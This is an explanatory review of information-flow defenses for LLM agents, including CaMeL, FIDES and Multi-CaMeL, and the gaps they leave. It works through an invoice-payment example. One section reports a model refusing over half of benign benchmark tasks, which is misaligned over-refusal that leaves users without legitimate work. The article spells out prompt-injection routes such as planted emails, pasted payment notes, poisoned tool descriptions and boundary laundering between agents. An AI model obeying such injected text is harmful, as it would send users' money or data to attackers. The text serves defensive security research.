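# What Information-Flow Defenses for AI Agents Leave Open: Trust Assumptions and Remaining Attacks

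## How agents with separated models and labels work, and what they promise

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Its developers supply tools, which are functions that can search a mailbox, send a message or move money, and a description of each tool. Given a request, the model returns either text for the user or the name of a tool and its arguments. The software runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. Before every call, the software joins the whole conversation, including the user's request and the tool results, into one string, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

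Prompt injection exploits that string. An attacker plants text in content the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a tool result, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Willison, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), says he named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Researchers call prompt injection "indirect" when the hostile instructions are in content the agent reads rather than in the user's own message.

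Suppose a user tells an agent, "Find the invoice from Acme, pay it if it is under £500, otherwise ask me, then send my accountant a summary." The invoice email contains a planted instruction to forward the user's recent mail to an outside address. When an undefended agent searches the mailbox, the email enters the conversation, and the model's next tool call may well forward that mail.

Developers first tried to make the model resist injected instructions. They trained it to give instructions in retrieved content less authority, marked untrusted text so that it stood out, repeated the user's task after that text, or filtered the text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, observe that such methods generally rely on learned behavior and give no hard guarantee. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection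 in LLM Agents*, which has not been peer reviewed, report that Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses with attacks tuned to each one. Most of the defenses had been published with near-zero attack success rates, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models. In coding environments, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, which matters when an attacker can retry by sending more emails.

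Programmers eliminated SQL injection where they replaced attempts to recognize hostile input with parameterized queries, which fix the structure of the command before any input goes in. Natural language has no grammar that would let a parser do the same inside a model. So a second group of defenses moves the decision out of the model and into a reference monitor, a deterministic program that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. How the model interprets the email then matters much less, because the monitor decides whether each action goes ahead.

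### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed the simplest design of this kind in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which splits the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request, decides what to do and has access to tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and Willison advised expecting it to "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is regular software, sits between them. Later work calls the privileged model the planner.

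In the invoice job, the planner requests a mailbox search, and the controller runs it and stores the email as $VAR1. The controller tells the planner only that $VAR1 exists. The planner then requests that the quarantined model extract the account number from $VAR1. The controller substitutes the real email, calls the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. To make the payment, the planner writes $VAR2 in the account field, and the controller fills in the number. No text from the email enters the planner's prompt. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories, such as "under £500" and "not under £500", the controller can verify that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner.

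The planted instruction now reaches only a model that cannot forward anything. Willison called his own design "pretty bad" because it is harder to build, degrades the user's experience and fails as soon as a bug leaks untrusted text to the planner. He also missed that the quarantined model still sets the value of $VAR2, so an instruction in the email can make it return the attacker's account number. The money then goes to the wrong account, even though the planner's decision was right and the controller carried it out correctly.

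### CaMeL: a plan in code, with a record on every value

Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, pointed out that flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their example, a user wants to send Bob a document, but an attacker can alter Bob's address in the meeting notes. Their defense, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models and also tracks each value from its source to the tool that uses it.

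The planner in CaMeL reads the user's request once and writes the whole job as a program in a restricted form of Python, a language that current models write well. For the invoice it might produce this:

```
mail    = search_email("Acme invoice")
invoice = quarantined("get amount and account number", mail,
                      returns={amount: number, account: string})
if invoice.amount < 500:
    pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
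else:
    ask_user("Pay Acme this amount?", invoice.amount)
summary = quarantined("summarize this invoice", mail, returns=string)
send_email(to=contact("accountant"), body=summary)
```

A custom interpreter runs the parsed code one node at a time, so it can track which variables derive from which others. It attaches a capability to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these two parts sources and readers. The more general term for a capability is a label, which records whether a value's source is trusted (its integrity) and who may see the value (its confidentiality).

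If the user trusts her own address book and has listed her accountant as a permitted reader of invoices, the labels look like this.

| Value | Where it came from | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `contact("accountant")` | the user's address book | trusted | anyone |
| `mail` | the mailbox, from an outside sender | untrusted | user, accountant |
| `invoice.amount`, `invoice.account` | the quarantined model, working on `mail` | untrusted | user, accountant |
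| `summary` | the quarantined model, working on `mail` | untrusted | user, accountant |

Before each tool call the interpreter runs a policy. In CaMeL a policy is a Python function that takes the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Someone has to write these functions. For the invoice job two rules will do:

```
pay:         allow if the account is trusted; otherwise the user must approve
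send_email:  allow if the recipient is trusted and may read the body;
             otherwise the user must approve
```

On an honest invoice for £320, the program takes the first branch and reaches `pay`. The account number came from an email, so it is untrusted, and the interpreter pauses for the user's approval. She checks the number against the one she has for Acme and approves the payment. The summary goes out without a prompt, since the accountant's address comes from the address book and the accountant may read invoices. To avoid approving payments like this one, a user could keep a list of saved payees, label it trusted, and have the planner take Acme's account number from it.

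If the planted instruction is back in the mailbox, it cannot add a line to the planner's program, because the planner finished the program before the software opened the mailbox. The program also has no line that forwards mail. The quarantined model may obey the instruction, but it can only return a number and two strings. If one of those strings is the attacker's account number, it still carries the untrusted label from `mail`, so `pay` still stops for approval. The theft now requires the user to approve an account number that is not Acme's. This is much safer than the undefended agent, but it depends on the user checking the account number.

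The readers column matters at the `send_email` call. If the summary had also drawn on a document that only the user may read, the interpreter would have kept only the readers common to both sources and blocked the message. Reader labels can also easily be too strict. When Costa and colleagues needed them for a benchmark, they took an email's readers to be its sender and recipients. By that rule, the accountant may not see Acme's invoice, so the harmless summary fails the check.

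The `if` line tests an untrusted amount, and the table has no entry for the test's influence on the steps it controls. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL has a strict mode in which the interpreter also tracks how each step depends on the conditions that control it.

### FIDES: one action at a time

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, builds on the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner chooses one action, the software carries it out, and the planner chooses the next. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) contrast CaMeL, which writes a complete plan up front, with FIDES, which chooses one action per turn and redacts tool outputs between turns.

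The labels in FIDES form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join and written ⊔. Integrity has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and T ⊔ U = U, so anything that mixes the two is untrusted. A confidentiality label can be the set of permitted readers, and the join of two such labels is their intersection. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text made from both. Since nobody can tell which parts of a prompt shaped a model's answer, the software gives each answer the join of the labels of everything in the prompt.

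Under that rule, one untrusted email in an ordinary agent's conversation makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the planner. When a tool result carries a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, the software stores the restricted parts in variables and shows the planner only their names. Fields with acceptable labels stay visible. The conversation keeps its trusted label as long as the planner works with the variable names rather than their contents.

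Sometimes the planner needs information about the content, as it does with the £500 limit. FIDES provides two tools for this. `query_llm` runs a quarantined model on a variable and forces the answer into a schema that the planner specifies. `inspect` reveals a variable to the planner, and from then on the conversation carries that variable's label. FIDES also introduces the idea of including the answer's type in its label. A policy can then accept untrusted yes-or-no values, which can carry only one bit of the attacker's influence, where it would block untrusted strings, which can carry a whole new instruction.

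On the invoice job the planner calls `search_email` and gets back a variable name in place of the body. It has `query_llm` return true or false for "is the amount under £500" and inspects the answer. A second `query_llm` call extracts the amount and account number into another variable, which the planner passes to `pay` by name. The software fills in the real values and checks the policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic ones. The integrity policy lets a consequential call through only if

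ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ_1 ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ_n is trusted,

where ℓ_f is the label of the model's decision to call the tool and the other terms are the labels of the arguments. The confidentiality policy lets a call send out a value only if everyone on the receiving end may read it. Applied as written, the first one blocks the payment, because both the account number and the yes-or-no answer are untrusted. The software reports the violation to the planner, which can go on with the rest of the job. A looser version would accept the single bit and check only the account, and would still block a payment to an account number taken from the email.

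A still looser policy would check only the decision to call the tool. Costa and colleagues say the policies in their benchmark runs do not check tool arguments, so under those policies a payment can go to whatever account the email supplied. Both systems can express the strict rule and the lax one, and the account number has the same label under either, so the protection of the money depends on which policy is chosen.

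The two systems also differ in what their policies can express. FIDES compares labels under one ordering. CaMeL's policies are code, so they can express rules that a comparison of labels cannot. But according to *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data from one query to the next, CaMeL's guarantee then depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete.

### Control-flow integrity, data-flow integrity and noninterference

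The claims that people make for these designs come in three strengths.

Control-flow integrity is the weakest guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that decides which tools run and in what order based on the values that tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it never leaves a plan that follows from the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. CaMeL has this property by construction. Untrusted data can still select among the branches already in the plan. For example, if an Acme email gives the amount as £499, the agent makes the payment, and if it gives £501, the agent asks the user. Control-flow integrity holds in both cases.

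Data-flow integrity closes that opening by preventing untrusted data from choosing which planned branch runs or filling an argument that matters for security, such as the payee's account. Foerster and colleagues say that separating the two models does nothing for data-flow integrity, because isolation fixes the structure of the run but the quarantined model still supplies the values. Labels and policies have to provide it. In later work, researchers often study the architecture with the policies off, so their results bear only on control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues did so because any particular set of policies would be an arbitrary choice, and Foerster and colleagues did so to get a worst case.

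Noninterference is the strongest guarantee. It means that changing only an agent's untrusted inputs never changes its trusted outputs. For secrets, it means that changing only the secret inputs never changes anything an observer can see. Language model outputs are randomized, so *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) states the property for probability distributions over outputs. Like nearly all work in the field, it leaves out what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

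The invoice job cannot fully satisfy noninterference, because the user asked for the payment to depend on the amount in the invoice, which is untrusted. Any system that does the job has to allow that influence, either as a deliberate exception or through the user's approval.

Costa and colleagues faced the same problem with secrets. Full noninterference, they write, would come close to banning every publicly visible tool call after any call that might have read something confidential, so they settled for explicit secrecy. This property concerns g, the combined effect on stored data of the sequence of tool calls that actually ran. If two data stores d₁ and d₂ agree on everything public, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must as well. This rules out copying a secret into a public place, but an observer may still be able to infer something from which sequence of calls ran. Their model also excludes timing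 and the length of network packets.

CaMeL has no comparable theorem. The CaMeL paper calls formalization a "crucial direction" for later work, as quoted by Garby and colleagues, who have proved noninterference for a small programming language for agents and checked the proofs by machine.

### Who the attacker is

The papers share most of a threat model. The attacker controls some of the content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a shared document, or an email. He wants the agent to take an action the user did not request, or to reveal data the attacker should not have. Narisetty and colleagues assume he knows the full design, including the policy, and can adapt to it. Foerster and colleagues assume he knows the user's task and the available tools, and can roughly predict the planner's plan. That assumption is generous to the attacker, but it is plausible for an assistant that pays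 invoices for thousands of customers, because it will write much the same program each time.

The trusted parts of the system are the user's message, the developer's instructions to the model, the tool descriptions, the models as the developer installed them, and the software that enforces the rules. Some tool outputs are also trusted. These might include results from a company's own database, but they would not include results from a public web search. Costa and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not watch the traffic to and from the model, though the attacker may see the effects of some tool calls.

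In the invoice example, the attacker is therefore anyone who can get an email into the user's mailbox and have it turn up in a search for "Acme invoice". The attacker needs no access to the user's computer, Acme's computers or the agent.

### What it costs

Researchers test most of these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, with attacks planted in the data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, who take the figures from the CaMeL paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack with no successful injection within its threat model, while an undefended agent completed 84%. They report that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives exactly the same multiples for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, which suggests that both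 papers are reporting the same measurements.

The loss in utility exceeds seven percentage points where the tools are dangerous. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on the banking tasks. FIDES shows a similar pattern. With GPT-4o and no attacker present, an ordinary agent without checks completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, while FIDES with its checks on completed 52.5%. Costa and colleagues found that many of the failures were intended, because a number of banking tasks consist of reading a file and doing what it says, which the policy is meant to prevent.

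In exchange, successful injections across the whole benchmark fell from 152 against the ordinary agent to none against FIDES. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three against FIDES, which the researchers excluded after reading them. They had also assigned the untrusted labels by checking which data fields the benchmark's attacks use, so every planted instruction was correctly labeled from the start. Someone labeling a real mailbox would not have a list of the fields that attackers will use.

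### Assumptions and gaps

The protection of the invoice job depends on the following conditions, and stops at the following limits.

- The user's message counts as trusted, so attacker text that gets into it, by copy and paste or through another agent, reaches the planner directly.
- The planner has to write the right program. It can make mistakes with no attacker involved.
- A false amount can steer a fixed plan into the payment branch.
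- A false account number can go into a payment that the user did request, if the policy does not check the account or the user approves without reading.
- An observer may learn protected facts from which branch ran, from an error or from timing.
- The summary can mislead the accountant without any forbidden action taking place.
- Policies cover only the tools and flows for which someone has written a rule.
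- The labels, the tools and the interpreter all have to be correct.
- An agent that works through a screen has actions such as "click at this point", which give a policy very little to check.
- An attacker who cannot redirect the agent may still be able to stop it from finishing.
- Most of the reported attack rates come from attacks that existed before the defense did.

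## Attacker text inside the trusted prompt

CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's own message as trusted, but it often contains other people's words. The user in the invoice example might paste a paragraph from a web page, attach a file from a supplier, or type a request that a caller dictated over the phone. The software receives all of this as one user message and labels it trusted. Tool descriptions also reach the planner as trusted text, so whoever writes one can influence the planner in a similar way.

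Willison wrote in 2023 that his two-model design would not work at all if attackers could trick users into pasting untrusted content. Narisetty and colleagues describe the labels in such a case as "wrong at the source". They argue that every labeling scheme depends on the first label being right, and that none of the systems they surveyed specifies well enough how to assign it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers the two-model design and plans written as programs, acknowledges that its patterns still allow injection through the user's prompt. However, the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) classes user and developer prompts as trusted input and reports that this is the general view.

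### How the text gets into the user's message

The simplest way for attacker text to enter the trusted prompt is through an uploaded document. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) describes an honest user who asks a commercial service to summarize a document that a third party prepared with hidden instructions. Many services join the developer's instructions, the user's question and the document into one prompt without strict boundaries, so the model may treat the hidden instructions as part of the request.

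Attacker text can also enter the user's prompt through a link. Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt, and clicking one opens the assistant with the prompt filled in. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to influence what an assistant remembers, typically by having it store the company as a trusted source. The companies hid these prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which free software can generate. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, but a thief could use the same kind of link.

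Browsers with built-in agents have added further routes into the trusted prompt. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company NeuralTrust disguised instructions as a web address and entered them in the address bar of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The bar accepts both addresses and commands, and Atlas treated the string as a user command. Fortune (2025) described a demonstration against the same browser that used buttons with hidden "copy to clipboard" actions, which let a web page change what the user pastes next.

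These cases all involve ordinary assistants, not CaMeL or FIDES, but they show that attackers can place text in the user's turn, the one place where both designs trust everything.

### The pasted payment note

Suppose the user looks up Acme's payment terms and lands on a page that an attacker controls. The page has a short "payment note" in ordinary business English, which gives a new bank account for Acme. She copies the note and pastes it under her usual request. The planner's job is to follow the user's message, and the note is part of that message, so a competent planner will use the new account:

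```
mail    = search_email("Acme invoice")
invoice = quarantined("get amount", mail, returns={amount: number})
if invoice.amount < 500:
    pay(account="<number from the note>", amount=invoice.amount)
else:
    ask_user("Pay Acme this amount?", invoice.amount)
```

The interpreter then checks the payment against the rule for `pay`, which allows the call if the account number is trusted. The planner wrote this number into the program after reading only the user's message, so the number counts as trusted and the payment goes through without an approval request. The summary for the accountant passes as before. When the attacker put his account number in the email, the interpreter stopped and asked the user for approval. He avoids that check by getting the same number into her message.

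FIDES gives much the same result. Its planner has read only the user's message, so FIDES trusts the conversation and any argument the planner writes from it. The looser policy, which tolerates one untrusted bit and checks only the account, now lets the payment through. The strict policy still blocks it if the amount comes from the email. If the note also states an amount and the planner uses that, nothing in the call is labeled untrusted, and it passes the strict policy too.

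No formal guarantee fails here. Control-flow integrity holds because the program follows the instruction that the software received. Noninterference does not cover the note because the software never labeled it untrusted.

Confidentiality labels offer better protection. If the note also asked for a copy of the user's recent mail to go to an outside address, the planner might include that step in the program. But the list of permitted readers is attached to the mail, not to the request, and the outside address isn't on it, so the `send_email` rule requires approval before the mail is sent. This protection disappears if the policy lets the user grant access simply by naming a recipient.

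### When one agent writes another agent's prompt

Agents that call other agents can have the same problem with no mistake by the user. In a common arrangement, an orchestrator takes the user's request and delegates parts of it to specialist agents, which it calls as if they were tools. Each specialist has its own planner and treats the orchestrator's message as its user's request. Suppose that the invoice job runs this way, with one agent for mail and another for payments. The orchestrator's planner could write:

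```
details = mailbox_agent("Return the latest invoice from Acme")
payments_agent(f"Pay this invoice if it is under £500: {details}")
```

The orchestrator's planner never receives the email, and its interpreter keeps the untrusted label on `details`. The second line then inserts the whole email into the payments agent's prompt. That agent's planner reads the attacker's text as part of a trusted request and can write the attacker's account number into its own program. The orchestrator doesn't pass the label along with the text, so the payments agent's rule for `pay` treats the number as trusted.

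Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and demonstrated it with a working attack. They set up an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2 as both planner and quarantined model. The user asked the system to summarize a table of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The table contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent wrote the same programs with and without the attack. The notification agent received the summary inside its request, and its planner added a line that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Each agent had control-flow integrity, but the system as a whole did not. The researchers had set no policies, and they give no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack works.

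They also prove that the problem arises in any system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, assuming users can make ordinary requests such as "fetch this and pass it on".

- If the agent with that tool has another agent below it, some request will make it call the tool and then write the lower agent's instructions from the result.
- If the agent with that tool is itself at the bottom, some request will make the agent above call it, read the answer, and call it again with instructions based on that answer.

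In both cases an agent plans from untrusted data, so the system lacks control-flow integrity. The proof shows only that such a request exists, but the condition is easy to meet because "summarize this and send it to Julie" is one.

Protecting each agent separately still blocks some attacks. In OMNI-Leak, an earlier attack by other researchers, text planted in public data makes a database agent read a private database. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it against agents that each used CaMeL, and it failed in all five trials. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but the design explains the result, because the database agent's planner finishes its program before any public data arrives.

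Researchers had already warned of the general problem. In 2023, Willison advised against feeding any of a quarantined model's output into a privileged one, even after it had passed through a chain of models. Narisetty and colleagues treat other agents' outputs as untrusted in their threat model. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, so testing them one at a time is not enough.

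### Multi-CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues published a fix, Multi-CaMeL, in October 2026. It splits the call from one agent to another into two arguments. `message` holds instructions, which the receiving agent's planner reads. `variables` holds data, which that planner can't read. Its program can fetch a variable by name while running, in the same way that it handles the result of a tool. The invoice call becomes:

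```
payments_agent(
    message="Pay the invoice in 'details' if it is under £500",
    variables={"details": details})
```

A planner might ignore this convention and put the email into `message`, so the interpreter enforces it. It rejects any call whose `message` depends on the output of a tool, even a trusted one, which is enough for control-flow integrity across the system. The interpreter also sends each variable's capabilities along with the variable, which is necessary for policies to work across agents. In the invoice job, the account number that the payments agent extracts from `details` keeps its untrusted label, so `pay` stops for approval.

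With both rules in place, the agents' programs combine into one large plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still choose between the plan's branches, as it can with a single agent.

To test the design, the researchers built MultiAgentDojo from the 97 tasks and 35 attack goals of AgentDojo. They divided the tools in each group of tasks among two to four specialist agents and put an orchestrator above them. The banking tools, for instance, went to separate agents for transactions, files and account settings. Each of five models faced 949 combinations of task and attack under each of three arrangements. In separate runs without attacks, they measured how many tasks each model completed. All figures are percentages.

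| Model | Attacks succeeding, no CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL in each agent | Attacks succeeding, Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
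| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. Nearly all of the successes without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. About nine attacks succeeded with CaMeL in each agent, all against the same two models and all through boundary laundering. In one, the user asked for feedback to be sent to two people about their websites, and a website contained a planted instruction to send someone else a link. The orchestrator pasted the page into its message to the Slack agent, which sent the link.

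The 0.2% success rate, from nine successful attacks, probably understates the risk of protecting each agent separately, because the benchmark's attacks were not designed for laundering. An attacker who knew that one agent would read his text as a request could tailor it to that agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues give a similar caution about GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack even without CaMeL. They say this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks on every frontier model it covered.

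Most of the drop in completed tasks comes from CaMeL itself. If Fable 5's refusals count as failures, the five models completed 67.6% of tasks on average without CaMeL, 44.1% with CaMeL in each agent and 35.5% with Multi-CaMeL. The researchers call the extra loss from Multi-CaMeL modest, which fits Fable 5 (one percentage point) better than GPT-4.1 (13.4 points) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (15.5 points). The last two each lost about a third of the tasks they had completed with CaMeL in each agent. With 97 tasks, most of these rates have a margin of error of nine or ten points, so the individual gaps are uncertain, although all five models did worse with Multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, the extra loss averaged 3.2 points, and 0.85 for the two strongest models.

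Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even with no attack present. The researchers suspect that it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. It completed 84.4% of the other 45 tasks with either form of CaMeL and 91.1% without CaMeL.

Most of the failures happened because the planners had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If a result showed that the job needed another step, the agent had no way to add it. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different asset or date range, and the orchestrator's program continued unchanged. The benchmark can also count an unfounded result as a success. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the website task as completed in the Multi-CaMeL run they print, although the orchestrator wrote its praise for the two sites into the program before any agent had opened them.

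Multi-CaMeL covers only systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent below the top has one parent and starts each call without history. If an agent kept its history between calls, its planner's prompt could contain untrusted text from an earlier answer. *SPA* addresses this problem across a user's successive requests by carrying labels from one request to the next. Agents that exchange messages as equals or share a memory remain an open problem. The researchers acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency that passes through a branch, so their rule about `message` has a gap in the current code. In the simplest case, the attacker could choose between messages that the planner had already written, which gives him much less power than writing one himself.

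*SafeFlow* (2026) takes another approach to systems with several agents. It uses the agents' messages and tool logs to reconstruct how data moved, then applies fixed rules to the result. The rules always give the same answer for the same reconstruction, but language models do part of the reconstruction, and their output can differ from run to run. An attacker who misled those models could change the rules' input. Multi-CaMeL doesn't need this reconstruction because its interpreter tracks the data directly.

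However, Multi-CaMeL does not defend against the pasted payment note. The note is in the user's own message, so the orchestrator may pass it as a trusted instruction to every agent it calls.

### Screening the prompt and tagging uploads

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose screening the user's message before the planner reads it. Their screener would check the reputation of any links, look for phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions, and measure how statistically unusual the text is. The only result they report is a delay of under 5 milliseconds, from unpublished internal tests. They don't say what share of attacks the screener catches or how often it blocks honest requests, so its value as a defense is unknown. Their reference entry for CaMeL also names the wrong paper, one about poisoning training data.

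The payment note would probably pass all three checks. It has no link, does not tell the model to ignore anything, and reads like thousands of genuine notices about changed bank details. An attacker who knew about the screener could keep his text within those limits. Tallam and Miller call static filters brittle and cite studies in which such filters blocked fewer than 30% of new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Replacing the word list with a model would not solve this. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a screening model can itself be injected, and Nasr and colleagues broke two such detectors, PromptGuard and Model Armor, with tuned attacks. A screener may still catch careless attacks, but it brings back the reliance on content filtering that CaMeL and FIDES were built to avoid.

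Willison suggested using a model here only to warn the user that pasted text might be an attack, so false warnings would do little harm. Yet in the same essay he predicted that users would learn to click "OK" on every approval request, and frequent false warnings would encourage the same habit.

*Design Patterns* suggests deleting the user's prompt once the system has acted on it. In its example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes an instruction to give a large discount. The system deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply, so the instruction can't affect it. This would not help with the payment note, because the note has already influenced the planner's program by the time the prompt is deleted.

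Tallam and Miller's other proposal fits these architectures better. They would attach a tag such as `from_user_upload` to every value taken from an uploaded file, and have policies keep those values out of irreversible actions unless someone with authority grants an exception. The tag depends on where the text came from, so rewording the attack does not remove it. If the payment note were in an attached file, the account number would have the tag and the policy would block `pay`. The planner must not read the file directly, though, or it could copy the number into its program as a trusted value. Multi-CaMeL's split between `message` and `variables` offers a model for this, with the user's typed words in `message` and her attachments in `variables`. An interface could treat pasted text like an attachment, since it can usually tell pasting from typing. Tallam and Miller report no test of the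 tag.

Tagging would cause a problem when the user wants the agent to follow a document. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) finds that agents installing software by following its instructions treat those instructions as trusted input. Hiding the instructions from the planner would prevent attacks through them, but it would also prevent the planner from doing the installation. A user who pastes a colleague's to-do list and asks the agent to work through it would have the same problem.

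If the user types the attacker's account number herself because someone on the phone told her to, the software has no record of where she got it. A stricter payment rule could still help by accepting only account numbers from her saved payees and asking her about any others, even one she typed. She would then have to confirm every new payee, and she might confirm this one too because she believes the caller.

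## Errors and outside influence in the planning model

When the user's message contains only her own words, CaMeL and FIDES keep the agent to what the planner decided, but neither checks whether the planner decided well. The planner may write a careless program from an honest request, or act on other text in its prompt, such as tool descriptions, earlier turns of the conversation or error messages. The model may also be too weak for the job, or someone may have tampered with it or its replies.

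### Careless plans from honest requests

The invoice program begins with `search_email("Acme invoice")`, which can return any message containing those words, including one that a stranger sent from an address unrelated to Acme. The program takes the amount and account number from the result without checking the sender against the user's address book. Control-flow integrity still holds, because no attacker text has reached the planner and the agent follows the program exactly.

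The rule for `pay` still requires the user to approve the stranger's account number, because the number is untrusted. The version with saved payees gives less protection. The planner takes Acme's account from the trusted list and the amount from the stranger's email, but the rule checks only the account. A fake invoice for £480 therefore makes the agent pay Acme £480 that the user does not owe. The stranger gains nothing unless he can collect from Acme, but the user is without the £480 until Acme returns it.

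A more careful planner would have limited the search to messages from Acme's address in the user's contacts. The policy could instead require the amount to come from a message sent by a saved contact. That would protect the user whatever the planner wrote, but the policy's author has to foresee the mistake.

The formal work makes the same assumption about the plan. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in the content it reads. The attacker learns something if he sends the same content in two runs that differ only in the user's secrets and sees different results. Dongol calls the agent relatively secure if the attacker could also tell any such pair of secrets apart with the reference agent, perhaps by sending different content. He checked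 his proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

In one of his examples, Alice allows her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who emails a meeting request. An attacker instead emails an instruction to send the calendar, and the model follows it. The agent still counts as secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the instruction also makes the agent send a password reset code, the agent is not secure, because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

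The plan therefore serves as the policy on what the agent may disclose. If Alice meant only her colleagues and the planner wrote "anyone", the verdict under Dongol's criterion would be the same. Dongol leaves the planner's correctness out of scope but shows how much a small disclosure in the plan can permit. Suppose the plan lets an outsider submit one guess at a secret and tells him whether it is right. An injection that reveals the whole secret is then relatively secure, because for any two secrets, some guess would distinguish them. The criterion covers leaks and not unwanted payments, but the £480 payment has the same cause, since a reference agent with the same program would also make it.

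AgentDojo cannot show how often planners make such mistakes. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out one of the benchmark's planted goals, so a plan that is too permissive in some other way does not affect the score.

### Tool descriptions

The planner has to know which tools exist, so its prompt normally includes their names, descriptions and parameters. Many agents load tools from other companies' servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and whoever runs the server writes the descriptions. The security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that put instructions for the model in a description. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of these attacks, points out that they work before any tool runs, whereas earlier benchmarks planted attacks in tool outputs. Even a tool's name can mislead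 the planner, according to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), which examines agents that find their tools by scanning folders.

Planning first does not protect against malicious text that the planner reads while planning. *DRIFT* (2025), a defense in which the planner writes down the expected calls and their parameters, describes the planning phase as having "no risk of injection attacks". *PlanGuard* (2026) claims "absolute security" for its isolated planner. These claims hold only if no attacker wrote any of the descriptions in the planner's prompt.

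Suppose the user has installed a currency converter from a company she knows little about. The converter's description says Acme has changed banks and gives a new account number. If the planner writes that number into its program, the payment goes through without approval, just as it did with the pasted payment note. If the description instead told the planner to get the number by calling the converter, the number would be a tool result, and an interpreter that labels the converter's results untrusted would stop the payment.

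Researchers have measured these attacks mostly on ordinary agents. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) reports success rates between 36.7% and 48.3% on three models, with 60 tests per model based on MCPTox's templates. The tests scored the model's decision and did not depend on any hostile document. In *A2M* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues optimized a malicious tool's description until agents tended to choose it. GLM-4.6 then called the tool in 93.6% of cases, averaged over four scenarios. The researchers optimized and tested the description on the same model, so the rate for other models could be lower.

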